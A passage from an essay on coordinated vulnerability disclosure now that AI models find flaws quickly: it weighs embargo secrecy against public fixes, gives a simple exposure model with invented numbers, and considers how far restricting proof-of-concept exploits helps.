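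A vague description never gave much protection, and it probably gives less now that a model can read every change to a repository as it appears. It is safer to keep the fix in a private branch until the release is ready, then publish both together. The Quillpix maintainer could invite Ruth and one or two trusted developers to review the fix there. But fewer people then check the repair, and a project with a dozen private fixes will spend time reconciling them. Madhavapeddy opened his pull request to get more reviewers, and three other people reviewed it. If a project can't arrange a private review, it should at least have someone ready to build the release as soon as the fix is merged.

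### How much secrecy still matters

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that keeping a report confidential may not be worth the trouble if attackers can find the same flaws with the same models. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), an essay for other maintainers, starts from the principle that open-source maintainers are free to ignore anything strangers send them. He used to tell new colleagues that security reports were an exception, because the reporter gave the project a rare insight and kept it confidential until the project could ship a fix. The project owed the reporter a prompt reply and credit, and the reporter owed nothing further.

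Valsorda thinks neither half of the bargain is worth much in 2026. Maintainers can run models as good as almost any security researcher, so the insight is no longer scarce. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. Attackers can run the models too, so they don't need a report to learn about a flaw. He admits in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months.

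Much of this is persuasive, particularly the point that an unverified report has little value. The weak point is his remark that attackers probably have the same triage bottleneck as defenders. If they do, a confirmed finding is valuable to them for the same reason it is valuable to a maintainer. An attacker with 500 candidates and no time to check them would save a lot of work by stealing the one Ruth has already reproduced. A published fix is similarly useful, because it confirms that the flaw was real.

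The case for secrecy also depends on how long a repair takes. Suppose attackers have the same chance of finding a flaw on each day, and would need *m* days on average. If the repair takes *T* days and the maintainer keeps the flaw secret, the expected time for which an attacker knows about it before the fix is:

*T* − *m*(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

If the maintainer announces the flaw immediately, attackers know about it for all *T* days. With some invented numbers:

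| Time to repair | Attackers' average time to find the flaw | Expected exposure if secret | Exposure if public at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90 days | 4.5 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20.5 days | 30 days |
| 3 days | 10 days | 0.4 days | 3 days |

Faster rediscovery makes secrecy much less effective when the repair is slow, as Valsorda would expect, but secrecy still helps a good deal when the repair is quick. The calculation also assumes that the repair takes the same time whether the flaw is kept secret or published immediately. In the middle row, immediate publication would be better if it brought in enough help to finish the repair within 20 days.

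The strongest argument against embargoes seems to be mostly about delay. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, wrote in April that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem while the maintainers do nothing. Allard (2026) replied on the same mailing list, in *Re*, that this had always been true. By December the Linux kernel project was sending AI-found bugs through its public process without an embargo, according to Rudra (2026) in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. The reasoning was that AI tools find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

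In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) calls the curl project's decision to take less severe reports in public a great idea. Bressers wants other projects to adopt something similar, partly to relieve maintainers who are overwhelmed by reports. But curl still handles high and critical flaws privately, and leaked exploits for those flaws would do the most damage.

The Linux distributor Red Hat takes the other side. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that a process driven by people and trust is still necessary even though AI finds flaws and creates exploits quickly. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) says that when someone finds a serious flaw, the main challenge is to give maintainers, distributors and operators clear information and enough time to protect their users.

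That time is most valuable when the repair is difficult. A model can write an exploit that works once on one version, but a maintainer's patch must not break anything for any user. Madhavapeddy gives this as one reason defenders have not sped up as much as attackers. PHP's developers needed 68 days to finish their fix, and announcing the flaw on the first day would have left every PHP site exposed until then.

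Even a few hours before a flaw becomes public can be useful. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case from November in which the security company Semgrep had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw. Its staff added protections to their product and prepared messages for customers. Another company then disclosed the flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Attackers could start working on the flaw while users had no patch to install.

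Red Hat's position has limits. Most operators learn about a flaw only when its embargo ends, so a longer embargo doesn't help them deploy the fix. *The Last Hurdle* (fatherlinux, 2026), which draws on 25 to 30 conversations about patching with users of Red Hat's Linux, reports that getting finished fixes into production is the last step and a hard one. Red Hat also gives up secrecy if an embargo leaks, and discloses the flaw publicly at once so that customers know about the risk.

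The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. When one maintainer can fix an ordinary flaw in a day, the formalities of an embargo may not be worth the trouble. An embargo is still needed when dozens of vendors must fix a flaw together. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more such flaws as people with AI tools examine the same widely used code.

### What restricting a PoC achieves

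While a flaw is unknown to outsiders, restricting the PoC keeps them from learning that it exists and how to exploit it. Attackers may still find it independently, so it's uncertain how long this protection will last, but it can cover most of a short repair. Hints about the flaw need guarding too. Madhavapeddy warns that a question on a mailing list, an odd change in a forgotten branch or a leak from an agent's context could be enough to start someone else's agent searching. Ruth should treat a ticket titled "Quillpix: memory error in image decoder", or a paraphrase in agent memory, almost as carefully as the script.

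After the fix is public but before many users have installed it, restricting the crashing image achieves little, because a strong model can often make one from the patch in minutes. Restricting the full exploit is still worthwhile, because building one costs money, takes hours or days when it succeeds, and failed for more than half the patches in Anthropic's tests. This supports Anthropic's policy of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full details (30 days for flaws reported from January 2027), at least for exploits that take control of a program. The benefit will shrink as models improve, and it can't last long enough to protect medical devices and industrial machines that go years without an update. Their owners need other protection, such as keeping them off the internet.

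After someone publishes a working exploit, restricting other copies of the same code achieves almost nothing. Ruth could then give the public version to firewall vendors and to companies that want to test their defences. She should first check that it works, because many of the React2Shell and PHP exploits did not. Her own script may be more reliable than the public one, or work on versions of Quillpix that the public one cannot attack. If so, Daniel should still keep her script under the same access rules until he destroys the key.
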